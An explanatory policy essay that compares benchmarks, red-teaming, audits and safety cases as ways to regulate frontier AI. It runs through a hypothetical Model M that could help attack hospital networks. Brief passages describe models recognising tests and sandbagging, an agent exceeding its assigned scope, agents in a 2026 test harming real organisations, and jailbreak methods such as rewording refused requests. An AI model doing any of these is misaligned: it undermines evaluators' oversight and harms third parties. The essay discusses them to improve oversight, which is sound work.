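# Benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and safety cases: four approaches to regulating AI risk compared

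## What a regulator has to decide about an AI system, and four kinds of evidence

Frontier models, which only a handful of companies build, are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write software, answer medical questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same skills can help someone break into a network or develop a weapon, so lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have begun to ask developers for evidence that they have the risks under control.

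That evidence comes in four main forms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare models. *Red-teaming* is an open-ended search by skilled people or by programs for ways to make a system cause harm or break its rules. In an *audit*, an independent party checks a company or a system against stated criteria and signs an opinion on whether it meets them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Accountants carried out audits and nuclear operators wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed either for AI.

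### The decision

A regulator has to decide whether a developer may train a model further, use it inside the company, or release it, and on what conditions. A framework document from METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, describes one way to approach this decision, drawing on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and on SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The developer compares the results of its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, judges how well its mitigations (measures to lower the risk) address the risk it measured, and then decides whether to go ahead. Under the EU Code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer has to repeat the process until every risk it has identified is acceptable. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking;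 and harmful manipulation.

A regulator has to consider more than a system's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if no outsider has access to it, and that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use only. Release also comes in degrees. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, after which anyone can run or alter the model. Or the developer can keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to watch for abuse and cut people off.

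This process needs an acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk or test performance at which the model may go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives one purely as an illustration, in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one-in-ten-million chance or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing alone cannot show that a risk is anywhere near that low, so the case for meeting such a criterion must also rest on argument. A thousand test runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 runs, and even that holds only if the runs resemble real use.

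Suppose a developer has built Model M, a frontier model that is good at programming and computer security. The developer wants to sell access to it over the internet and tells the regulator that, with its safeguards, Model M does not enable a low-skilled attacker to disable a hospital network.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

That sentence about Model M combines several claims, and a regulator has to separate them before it can say what evidence would be relevant.

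*Capability* is what the model can do when testers try hard to bring it out with better prompts, extra tools or further training. (Testers call this elicitation.) For example, a regulator may need to know whether Model M can break into a hospital's systems, spread from machine to machine and lock the patient records while the person instructing it understands almost none of what is happening.

*Propensity* is what the model tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, treated capability and propensity as separate things to test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Capability testers look for skills such as designing a cyber weapon or copying the model's own weights to another server to escape oversight, while alignment testers examine whether the model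 is inclined to use such skills to cause harm. The EU Code also separates the two. Among its examples listed by the law firm BCLP, offensive hacking is a capability, while lawlessness and misalignment with human intent are propensities.

*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a capability from causing harm, such as refusals the developer trains into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, access limits, and monitoring. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm that remains with those safeguards in place, given the people who will actually use Model M and the hospitals they might attack.

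A weak result on capability is the most conclusive finding. If testers try hard and Model M still cannot carry out the attack, its propensities and safeguards hardly matter for this particular claim. A strong result proves much less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits this asymmetry to a researcher named Righetti and gives an example from biology: a model that can answer questions about the subject cannot necessarily help a non-expert create a bioweapon. Similarly, Model M might solve every hacking exercise in a test set and still leave a novice stuck where a real hospital's network differs from the exercise. The reliability of a weak result also depends on how hard the testers tried. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

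Good behaviour does not show that a model lacks skill, either. Model M may refuse every plain request for attack code, but this is evidence only of its propensity to refuse requests worded that way, and it may comply with another wording. Propensity can also cause harm when there is no attacker. A customer might use Model M for legitimate security testing, and the model might break into a machine outside its assignment. The developer's claim covers only low-skilled attackers, so a regulator could accept it in full and still learn nothing about this case.

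*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability tests to decide whether a model needs mitigations, and red-teaming to decide whether those mitigations are enough. For the capability tests, the developer defines a threshold at which misuse could occur, ties it to a score, and typically argues that a model below that score needs no mitigations. A clean red-team report covers only the system that the team attacked, so it no longer applies if a thief copies Model M's weights and runs them elsewhere without the filters and monitoring.

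Buhl and colleagues list the arguments open to a developer, which closely follow these divisions. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause such harm. Each argument needs its own evidence. Because the claim about Model M includes the words "with its safeguards", its developer has to make the argument from safeguards, which suggests that the model is capable of causing such harm.

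### How the four approaches fit together

People use the names of the four approaches loosely. Bogen (2025), whose team analysed hundreds of assessment efforts, observes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that some people use "red-teaming" to mean a broad search for unforeseen harms, while others use it to mean an investigation of one specific line of attack. People use "audit" just as loosely. She worries that a law can require one of these by name, and a company can supply something that fits the name, without making anyone safer.

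Bogen sorts assessments on two scales. The first is specificity, which runs from broad early red-teaming, where people probe a system without a fixed list of harms, to narrow benchmarks. The second is independence, which runs from the team that built the model to outsiders with no contract with the company. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, shows why the scales have to be separate. It requires an independent audit that measures a specific bias metric, so it combines an audit with something very like a benchmark. Bogen considers this excellent for comparing organisations but poor at finding new kinds of discrimination.

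Benchmarks and red-teaming produce evidence, and an audit determines who checks it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. The audits they propose include both, with deep access to non-public information, and require a meaningful set of standards to audit against. An independent auditor who faithfully repeats a poor benchmark still gets an unreliable result, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

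A safety case sets out how the developer must argue from the evidence and who bears the burden of proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from the safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers a specific application in a specific environment and engineers maintain it throughout the system's life. Buhl and colleagues break it into four parts: an objective (what "safe enough" means here), an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. The conclusion must be about an outcome, so "We used the best available tests" does not qualify, because it describes a process. The system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

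A single file can therefore contain all four kinds of evidence. Model M's developer might write a safety case that cites a benchmark report and a report from outside red-teamers, have an auditor review it, and send the result to the regulator. Legal regimes differ in which of these documents determines the outcome, and a regime is *centred* on the document that does. If the law bars release above a certain score on a hacking benchmark, the regime is centred on the benchmark, even if the developer also hires red-teamers. If Model M may go on sale once an accredited auditor signs off, the regime is centred on the audit, whatever test results the auditor reviewed.

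### Three types of regulation

Regulators faced this kind of choice long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity they target. *Prescriptive* regulation, which they call technology-based, applies to the firm's actions and specifies the equipment to install or the steps to follow. *Performance-based* regulation applies to the output. For instance, a rule may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer decide how to stay under the cap. *Management-based* regulation applies to planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and, in many versions, follow those procedures.

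American meat processing is one example of management-based regulation. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to map its production process, find the points at which it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can inspect the records, take its own samples, and find a plant in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

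On their account, which type suits an industry depends mainly on two conditions. Prescriptive rules work when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because the regulator can then find one good method for all of them. Performance rules work when the regulator can measure the output, or a well-correlated proxy, at reasonable cost. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, but it still depends on whether the regulator can make firms plan in good faith and carry out their plans.

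*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is such a case because the technology changes quickly, its uses are too varied for one design standard, and its harmful outputs are often too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. The paper allows an exception for narrow tools. For example, an AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brakes.

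A performance rule would suit the claim about Model M better than it would suit a chatbot, but less well than a set of brakes. The claim is narrow enough that a test could be designed for it. But the public cares about hospital outages, and the regulator cannot wait for those to happen so that it can count them. It has to measure a proxy instead, and the rule is only as useful as the proxy's correlation with the harm.

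Placing the four approaches among the three types takes some care, because the same activity can serve more than one:

- A benchmark with a legal cut-off is performance-based. Coglianese and Lazer class product safety tests this way. If the law only orders the developer to run a named benchmark, with no pass mark, the rule is prescriptive.
- Red-teaming usually enters law as a management duty, and Coglianese and Crum list it among the practices a regulator could require. It would become a performance rule if the law said how much resistance to attack is enough.
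- An audit can enforce any of the three types, and it reaches no further than the rule behind it. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner has to certify the plan. The law does not require the firm to carry it out.
- A safety case is management-based in procedure, since the developer chooses its own methods and documents them, but the conclusion it has to defend is a level of performance.

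### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous system or by blocking a safe one, and both errors do harm. If Model M is dangerous and goes on sale, hospitals may lose their computer systems while patients are in surgery. If it is safe and the regulator blocks it, the hospitals' security staff lose a tool that might have found vulnerabilities before attackers did. Coglianese and Crum emphasize the harm done by blocking systems, and they want regulators to compare a system's mistakes with those of the people it would replace or assist.

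An example with invented numbers shows how the errors trade off. Suppose clearing a dangerous Model M would do 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. To minimise expected harm, the regulator should clear the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. Before testing, the regulator puts that probability at 10%. Its tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the tests don't flag Model M, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%, which is still too high to clear it. If the tests flagged 95% of dangerous models, the same result would lower the probability to about 0.6%, and the regulator could clear the model.

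The key quantity is the sensitivity of the tests, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds a formal model around it. In this model, r(y) is the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach danger level y, setting aside any tests for levels above y. Because r depends on y, a good record of catching mild dangers does not guarantee that testers will catch severe ones. A regulator assessing a new frontier model has no firm value for r at any level.

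With evidence this thin, the burden of proof often decides the case. *International Agreements on AI Safety* presents two views. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would persuade them and the public beyond doubt. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, which they say is common practice in high-risk sectors. If Model M's test results are ambiguous, it goes on sale under the burden of proof Righetti assumes, and the regulator risks clearing a dangerous system. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule it stays off the market, and the regulator risks blocking a safe one. The regulator can ease this choice only with more sensitive and more specific evidence, not with better paperwork.

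### Five questions for each approach

The differences between regimes centred on benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and safety cases are clearest when a regulator uses each to answer the same questions about Model M.

1. What does it measure? It may be capability, propensity, the strength of the safeguards, the conduct of the company, or an overall judgement of risk.
2. Who does the work? Bogen finds a trade-off here: insiders have the access, while outsiders have the freedom to raise concerns but often cannot see enough of the system to dig deeply.
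3. What counts as passing? A score below a line is easy to check. "The regulator found the argument convincing" is not, and two regulators might disagree.
4. What does it assume? A benchmark cut-off, for example, takes for granted that the score tracks what a novice could do to a real hospital.
5. How does it fail? This includes which of the two errors it tends towards, and whether anyone would find out before an attack did.

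## Regulation by benchmark scores

A regulator that relies on a benchmark makes the hard decisions before it assesses any model: which harm it is concerned about, which tasks represent that harm, and what score is too high. It then only has to run the test and read the result.

### From a feared harm to a legal cut-off

Applied to Model M, the procedure would run like this:

1. Choose the harm. The regulator picks something specific enough to test, such as a low-skilled attacker disabling a hospital network.
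2. Build tasks that stand for it. Nobody can let a model loose on a working hospital, so security specialists write 100 exercises on simulated networks, such as getting in, moving to a second machine or locking a database.
3. Fix the elicitation and the scoring. The rules state which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and what counts as solving an exercise.
4. Set a threshold, here 60%.
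5. Attach a legal consequence. A model that solves 60 or more of the exercises may not go on sale, and a model that solves fewer may.

Model M solves 56, so it goes on sale.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a *phenomenon*, the abstract thing researchers want to know about. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Academic benchmarks end with a score, but a regulator also sets a threshold and attaches a legal consequence to it. The regulator therefore needs the task and metric to represent the phenomenon well, because a flaw in either can put a dangerous product on the market or keep a safe one off it.

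### How the EU's AI Act uses scores

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, gives benchmarks a more modest role. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk", and carries extra duties, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

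Annex XIII lists the criteria for the Commission's own decisions. Several appear in *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the European Commission's edition of the Act: the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) notes that the annex also includes benchmarks and evaluations. The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

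A compute threshold selects models for scrutiny. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will need before it starts, so regulators can identify a model early. That figure does not show what the finished model will do, so exceeding the threshold is a reason to inspect a model, not proof that it is dangerous. A benchmark score that bars a sale, by contrast, is used to judge the model itself. A mistake in the selection rule means that a developer does needless paperwork or a model escapes closer inspection, whereas there may be no later stage at which anyone would notice a mistake in the judging rule.

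Article 51 uses benchmark scores only to select models for the class, not to approve or bar their sale. Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it under "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). This duty is prescriptive but has no pass mark, and it depends on good protocols being available. In late 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no standards for the quality of such evaluations. The EU Code of Practice has since supplied some of the detail.

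The compute threshold shows how a number in a statute becomes outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Two months earlier, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and given work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

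### What a benchmark trigger could look like

Recital 111 treats compute as a starting point and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The most detailed plan for doing so is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, three outside experts working for the Commission's science service. The proposal is not the Commission's position.

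Their worked example uses four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (programming). They collected the scores of more than 30 models and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They treat that combination as a measure of general capability. To calculate it for a model, the regulator writes each test result as a fraction and multiplies it by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. The regulator then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

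The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline. The experts used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A hypothetical model with 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four tests would score 1.37 and fall into the class.

To save money, the experts suggest running the tests in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further and does not count as having high-impact capabilities. The next stage has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% in mathematics. They call these percentages illustrative. Only models that clear both stages take the remaining tests, which in the full version of the plan include expensive, long programming tasks.

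### The case for a fixed score

The strongest practical argument for regulating by benchmark scores is that everyone knows the rule in advance. Vanschoren points out that the systemic-risk label has substantial economic consequences, and that a badly drawn one could burden small firms in particular. With a published formula, a developer can run the tests itself and plan accordingly, and two developers with the same scores get the same treatment. Developers have no such assurance when the Commission decides under Annex XIII, weighing user numbers against autonomy and data quality. A formula also gives lobbyists little room to influence the result, and a court can check the calculation.

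Scores are also cheap to produce. Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Developers already publish their scores on many benchmarks because customers look at them.

Outsiders can also find the faults in a public test. Vishwarupe and colleagues rank types of evidence by how easily an independent researcher could repeat the work. They rate ordinary capability benchmarks as moderate, since the questions are often public, and summaries of red-teaming as minimal, since these are usually prose without a protocol. Much of the criticism of benchmarks was possible because critics could read the questions. A confidential expert judgement may have worse faults that nobody can find.

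None of this helps if the score means something other than what the regulator thinks it means.

### Does the test measure the harm?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have to test for things they cannot observe directly, like personality.

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with the problem. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and filtered them by keyword and with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.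 Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

When two experts coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review also covered only academic conferences, so it left out the tests that AI companies build and release without formal peer review, which may be better or worse. A regulator would still be unwise to assume that a benchmark is valid because it is popular.

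In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. They used language models, which they had checked against human experts' labels, to assign 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to these categories. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This is less surprising given that two question sets, one on general knowledge and one on social bias, supply about nine-tenths of the total, and that the researchers left out coding tests. Still, the results show that a regulator cannot simply borrow the scores that developers already publish.

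Defenders reasonably reply that a test need not resemble the harm very closely if one general ability underlies most scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which three components accounted for 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results, and other work in which models kept roughly the same ranking across benchmarks. Consistent rankings are nearly enough for Article 51, because its criterion is whether a model ranks among the most advanced.

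To assess the claim about hospitals, a regulator has to know whether a novice could do the damage with Model M's help. Model M's ranking can't establish this, because even the third-best model in the world may be able to help. Vanschoren warns that a model below the frontier on general tests can still be dangerous in a particular field. He therefore wants a second trigger based on safety benchmarks for specific harms. He says these benchmarks are much less mature than the capability tests, and he thinks they need to be used alongside human red-teamers.

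Even 100 hacking exercises written for the purpose leave out parts of a real attack. An exercise begins with a target and a goal, while a real novice has to choose a target, notice when Model M is wrong, and avoid the hospital's security staff for days. The score could therefore overstate the danger, or understate it if real hospitals run older and weaker software than the specialists simulated.

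### How hard did the testers try?

Model M scored 56 with the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the test rules allowed, but attackers do not have to follow those rules.

Benchmark scores depend on how the test is set up. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought MMLU-Pro might be nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the maximum score, but most of the best results came from elaborate procedures that showed the model 32 worked examples and took the best of eight answers. Their own protocol allows no examples and, for tests of longer jobs, provides only a basic set of tools. They argue that this simpler set-up is enough because they need only the relative differences between models. That is fair for a rule about who belongs to the top group. It would be a mistake to use the same protocol for Model M, where the danger to hospitals depends on the model's absolute level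 of ability.

Repeated attempts can make a model much more likely to succeed. Suppose Model M solves an exercise on one try in five. A test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once, and in hacking it is usually obvious when an attempt has worked. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers the model gave only rarely, so the model could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one try.

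Elicitation also continues after a model is released. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists *scaffolding* (software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work) among the improvements that complicate any assessment before release. Within months, customers could build better scaffolding for Model M, which might raise its score above 60% without any change to the model itself.

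A rule that penalises high scores gives developers a reason to try less hard, or to train the model to do badly on the test. The staged procedure makes this easier than it would be under the formula alone. The hypothetical model above, which scored 1.37, would need to lose more than 11 percentage points on GPQA-diamond to get under the 0.99 line, but losing just over five points on MMLU-Pro would screen it out at the first stage. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to restrain developers, because customers read a low score as a sign of a poor model. That is probably true for tests of general knowledge, where firms like to boast about their scores, but it is harder to believe for a hacking test, where a low score is good publicity.

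### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks contain mistakes. Hobbhahn and colleagues preferred MMLU-Pro to the original MMLU partly because the original's answer key contained errors. They also acknowledge that some questions in GPQA-diamond may have wrong answers or no answer.

The direction of a scoring error matters to a regulator. Suppose 10 of the 100 hacking exercises are broken, so that the scoring program rejects every correct solution to them. Model M's 56 successes then come from 90 sound exercises, a success rate of 62%, and it should have failed. Broken exercises of this kind make a model look less capable than it is, so the regulator clears a dangerous system.

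*Contamination* can instead raise scores. Test questions and their answers get into the data on which developers train their models, often by accident, and a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. They think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, partly because developers who work for years to improve on a well-known test end up with methods fitted to it. Contamination would exaggerate the danger on Model M's hacking test but understate it on a test of refusals, since a model that has seen the forbidden questions can learn to refuse those and little else.

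Outsiders can seldom tell how much test material has leaked into a model's training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed this overlap.

A *saturated* benchmark can't distinguish between frontier models. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In May 2025 they already thought it plausible that HumanEval, one of the four tests in their own formula, was saturated. If the law still sets a 60% cut-off on a saturated test, every frontier model scores above it and fails, and the regulator must either ban them all or stop applying the rule.

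### Does the model behave the same way in use?

Some AI models can apparently recognise when they are being tested, a capacity researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly", and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

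Evaluation awareness most directly undermines tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass without showing how it ordinarily behaves. On a capability test, the model might hold back and solve 56 exercises when it could have solved 80. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three safeguards (reputation, a ban on training on the test questions, and whistleblowers), all meant for a developer who cheats. These would do little about a model that underperformed without anyone at the company intending it.

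A model might recognise every test and still perform as well as it can, but a regulator could not tell from the score alone whether it had. Fixed tests are probably the easiest to recognise, because their questions look alike and many are public.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Even if the score of 56 is accurate, the regulator still has to explain why the threshold is 60. Ideally, it would know how the chance of a successful attack on a hospital rises with the score, and would set the threshold where that chance becomes intolerable. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't claim to know any such relationship for their own basket. They leave the enforcement authority to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and say that 0.99 has no special meaning.

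They also recommend revising the threshold every six months as the frontier advances, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore leave the class in July even though it can still do everything it could do in January. A moving threshold makes sense for directing scarce inspectors towards the newest systems, but it would be absurd as a limit on harm, because a hospital's defences do not improve when another company releases a better model.

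Companies have had the same trouble with their own thresholds. Kasirzadeh analysed the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the AI company Anthropic set out how it would match its precautions to its models' abilities. She treated the policy as an instrument for inferring the risk of catastrophe, which can't be observed, from things that can, such as test results. She found, among other problems, that its numerical thresholds lacked rigorous justification. She also pointed out that several models might each stay below a threshold but exceed it together. An attacker could use two models that had both passed, Model M to get into the network and another firm's model to write the software that locks the records.

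One can defend an arbitrary score threshold by comparing it to a speed limit. Nobody can show that 50 km/h is safe and 51 is not, yet the limit saves lives, partly because drivers can't argue about it after the fact. By fixing a score threshold beforehand, the regulator likewise stops people from finding reasons why 63 is acceptable once Model M has scored 63. But the comparison depends on the well-established link between speed and injury, and a similar link between scores on a hacking benchmark and actual harm has yet to be established.

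### What better tests could repair

**Secret questions.** The regulator can keep some exercises secret. Vanschoren cites AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, which mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. If Model M solved 56% of the public exercises and 35% of equally hard secret ones, the regulator would suspect a leak. But outsiders can't find broken items among the secret exercises. For research papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise in which a confidential panel examines material too dangerous to publish, and a regulator could adopt something similar. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can also see the questions, so they don't stay secret.

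Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months and dropping whatever has become saturated. This would keep the tests current, but it would remove some of the predictability that made scores attractive, since a developer might begin training under one test and finish under another. It also depends on officials making the updates, and the history of the 10^25 figure suggests they may not.

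Before testing, the developer would register an elicitation plan stating the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation it will use, and could not quietly cut them later. Hobbhahn and colleagues add a useful rule that if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer said it used, the regulator's result counts. A registered plan can still be weak, so the regulator would do better to treat it as a minimum and let its own testers go further.

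A human trial is the most direct way to find out whether Model M helps novices. The regulator recruits people without security training, randomly assigns half to work with Model M and half to work with ordinary internet access, and counts how many in each group disable a copy of a hospital network. The regulator then measures something much closer to the harm instead of guessing what a benchmark score implies. The test might also be harder for a model to recognise, because the participants' requests would look more like ordinary use than a fixed list of exercises does.

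Such trials are slow and need a lot of people. If 5% of novices would succeed without the model and 15% with it, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By the time it finished, the developer might have a new model for sale. It would be sensible to run a human trial occasionally to find what benchmark score goes with a real increase in novices' success, and to set the threshold at that score. This works only while new models resemble the old ones closely enough for the relationship between score and success to hold.

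### How much 56 out of 100 can tell

Suppose the exercises are sound and secret, the testers tried hard, Model M behaved normally, and 60% is the right threshold. Suppose also that the 100 exercises are a random sample of all the attacks the regulator cares about. The score still depends partly on chance, because another sample of 100 could have given a different score.

For a success rate p measured on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Model M, this is √(0.56 × 0.44/100), or about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Model M's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%. The 60% threshold is well inside that range. A model with a true rate of 65%, which ought to fail, would score below 60% and go on sale about one time in eight.

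More exercises would narrow the interval. If Model M kept solving 56%, the regulator would need about 590 exercises before the interval no longer reached 60%. To save money, however, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 tasks from one set of 500 programming tasks, and with 50 tasks the interval can be as wide as 14 points either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

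With a sample of 100, legislators have to decide who bears the uncertainty. If the score itself must be below 60, Model M passes. If the upper end of the interval must be below 60, a developer needs a score of 50 or less, and Model M fails. Both rules use the same test and threshold, and differ only in the burden of proof. Legislators who specify only "60%" in a statute may not realize that they have chosen the more lenient rule.

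The problem is harder for tests of safeguards, because the regulator hopes to see no failures. Suppose testers draw 300 requests at random from the harmful requests people might send, and Model M refuses every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 0.01, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, after n trials without a failure, this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

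An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate still allows many failures if a model is used widely enough. If customers send Model M two million harmful requests in a year, the test is compatible with as many as 20,000 failures. To show at the same level of confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The bound also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If Model M complied with 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognised nine tests in ten and refused those requests, its failure rate under test would be 0.5%. It would then have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. If it did, the regulator would report an upper bound of 1% for a model whose real failure rate is 5%.

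Attackers choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. Someone who wants Model M's help will reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal which wording to try next.

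## Regulation by red-teaming

Red-teamers search for faults the way a skilled attacker would. Under regulation based on red-teaming, a model can go on sale once a capable team has tried to make it cause harm and failed, or once the developer has repaired whatever the team found. The regulator then has to decide how strongly a failed search suggests that the model is safe.

### How an exercise runs

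Suppose a regulator hires a team to try to disprove the claim that Model M, with its safeguards, does not enable a low-skilled attacker to disable a hospital network.

The team starts with a *threat model*, a description of the attacker and the attacker's aim and resources. Here the attacker might be someone with a paid account, an ordinary laptop and no security training who wants to lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The threat model determines what counts as a finding. If an expert on the team gets past Model M's refusals with a trick that no novice would think of, the claim about low-skilled attackers seems to hold, but only until someone posts the trick on a forum and novices can use it. A careful threat model therefore states whether it covers tricks that attackers copy from others.

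Next, the *rules of engagement* define which systems the team may attack, which tools it may use, and when it has to stop. They need particular care when the model itself does the attacking. In a 2026 test by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, some agents took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. OpenAI, which had a model in the test, reports that the instructions identified the simulated networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. The testers had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them which uses were allowed.

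The team's level of access also determines what it can test. It may see only what a customer sees, or it may get a version of the model without refusals and filters. It may also be able to read the model's reasoning and inspect its internal workings. The team tests the safeguards when they are on and the model's capability when they are off. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A result from such a version can't settle the claim about Model M, because that claim is about the model "with its safeguards".

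The budget sets how many people search, how skilled they are, how long they have and how much computing power they can use. The team then grades what it finds. An answer found in any textbook might get the lowest grade. The highest would go to a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets round a model's safety rules in general, because it opens up many forbidden subjects at once.

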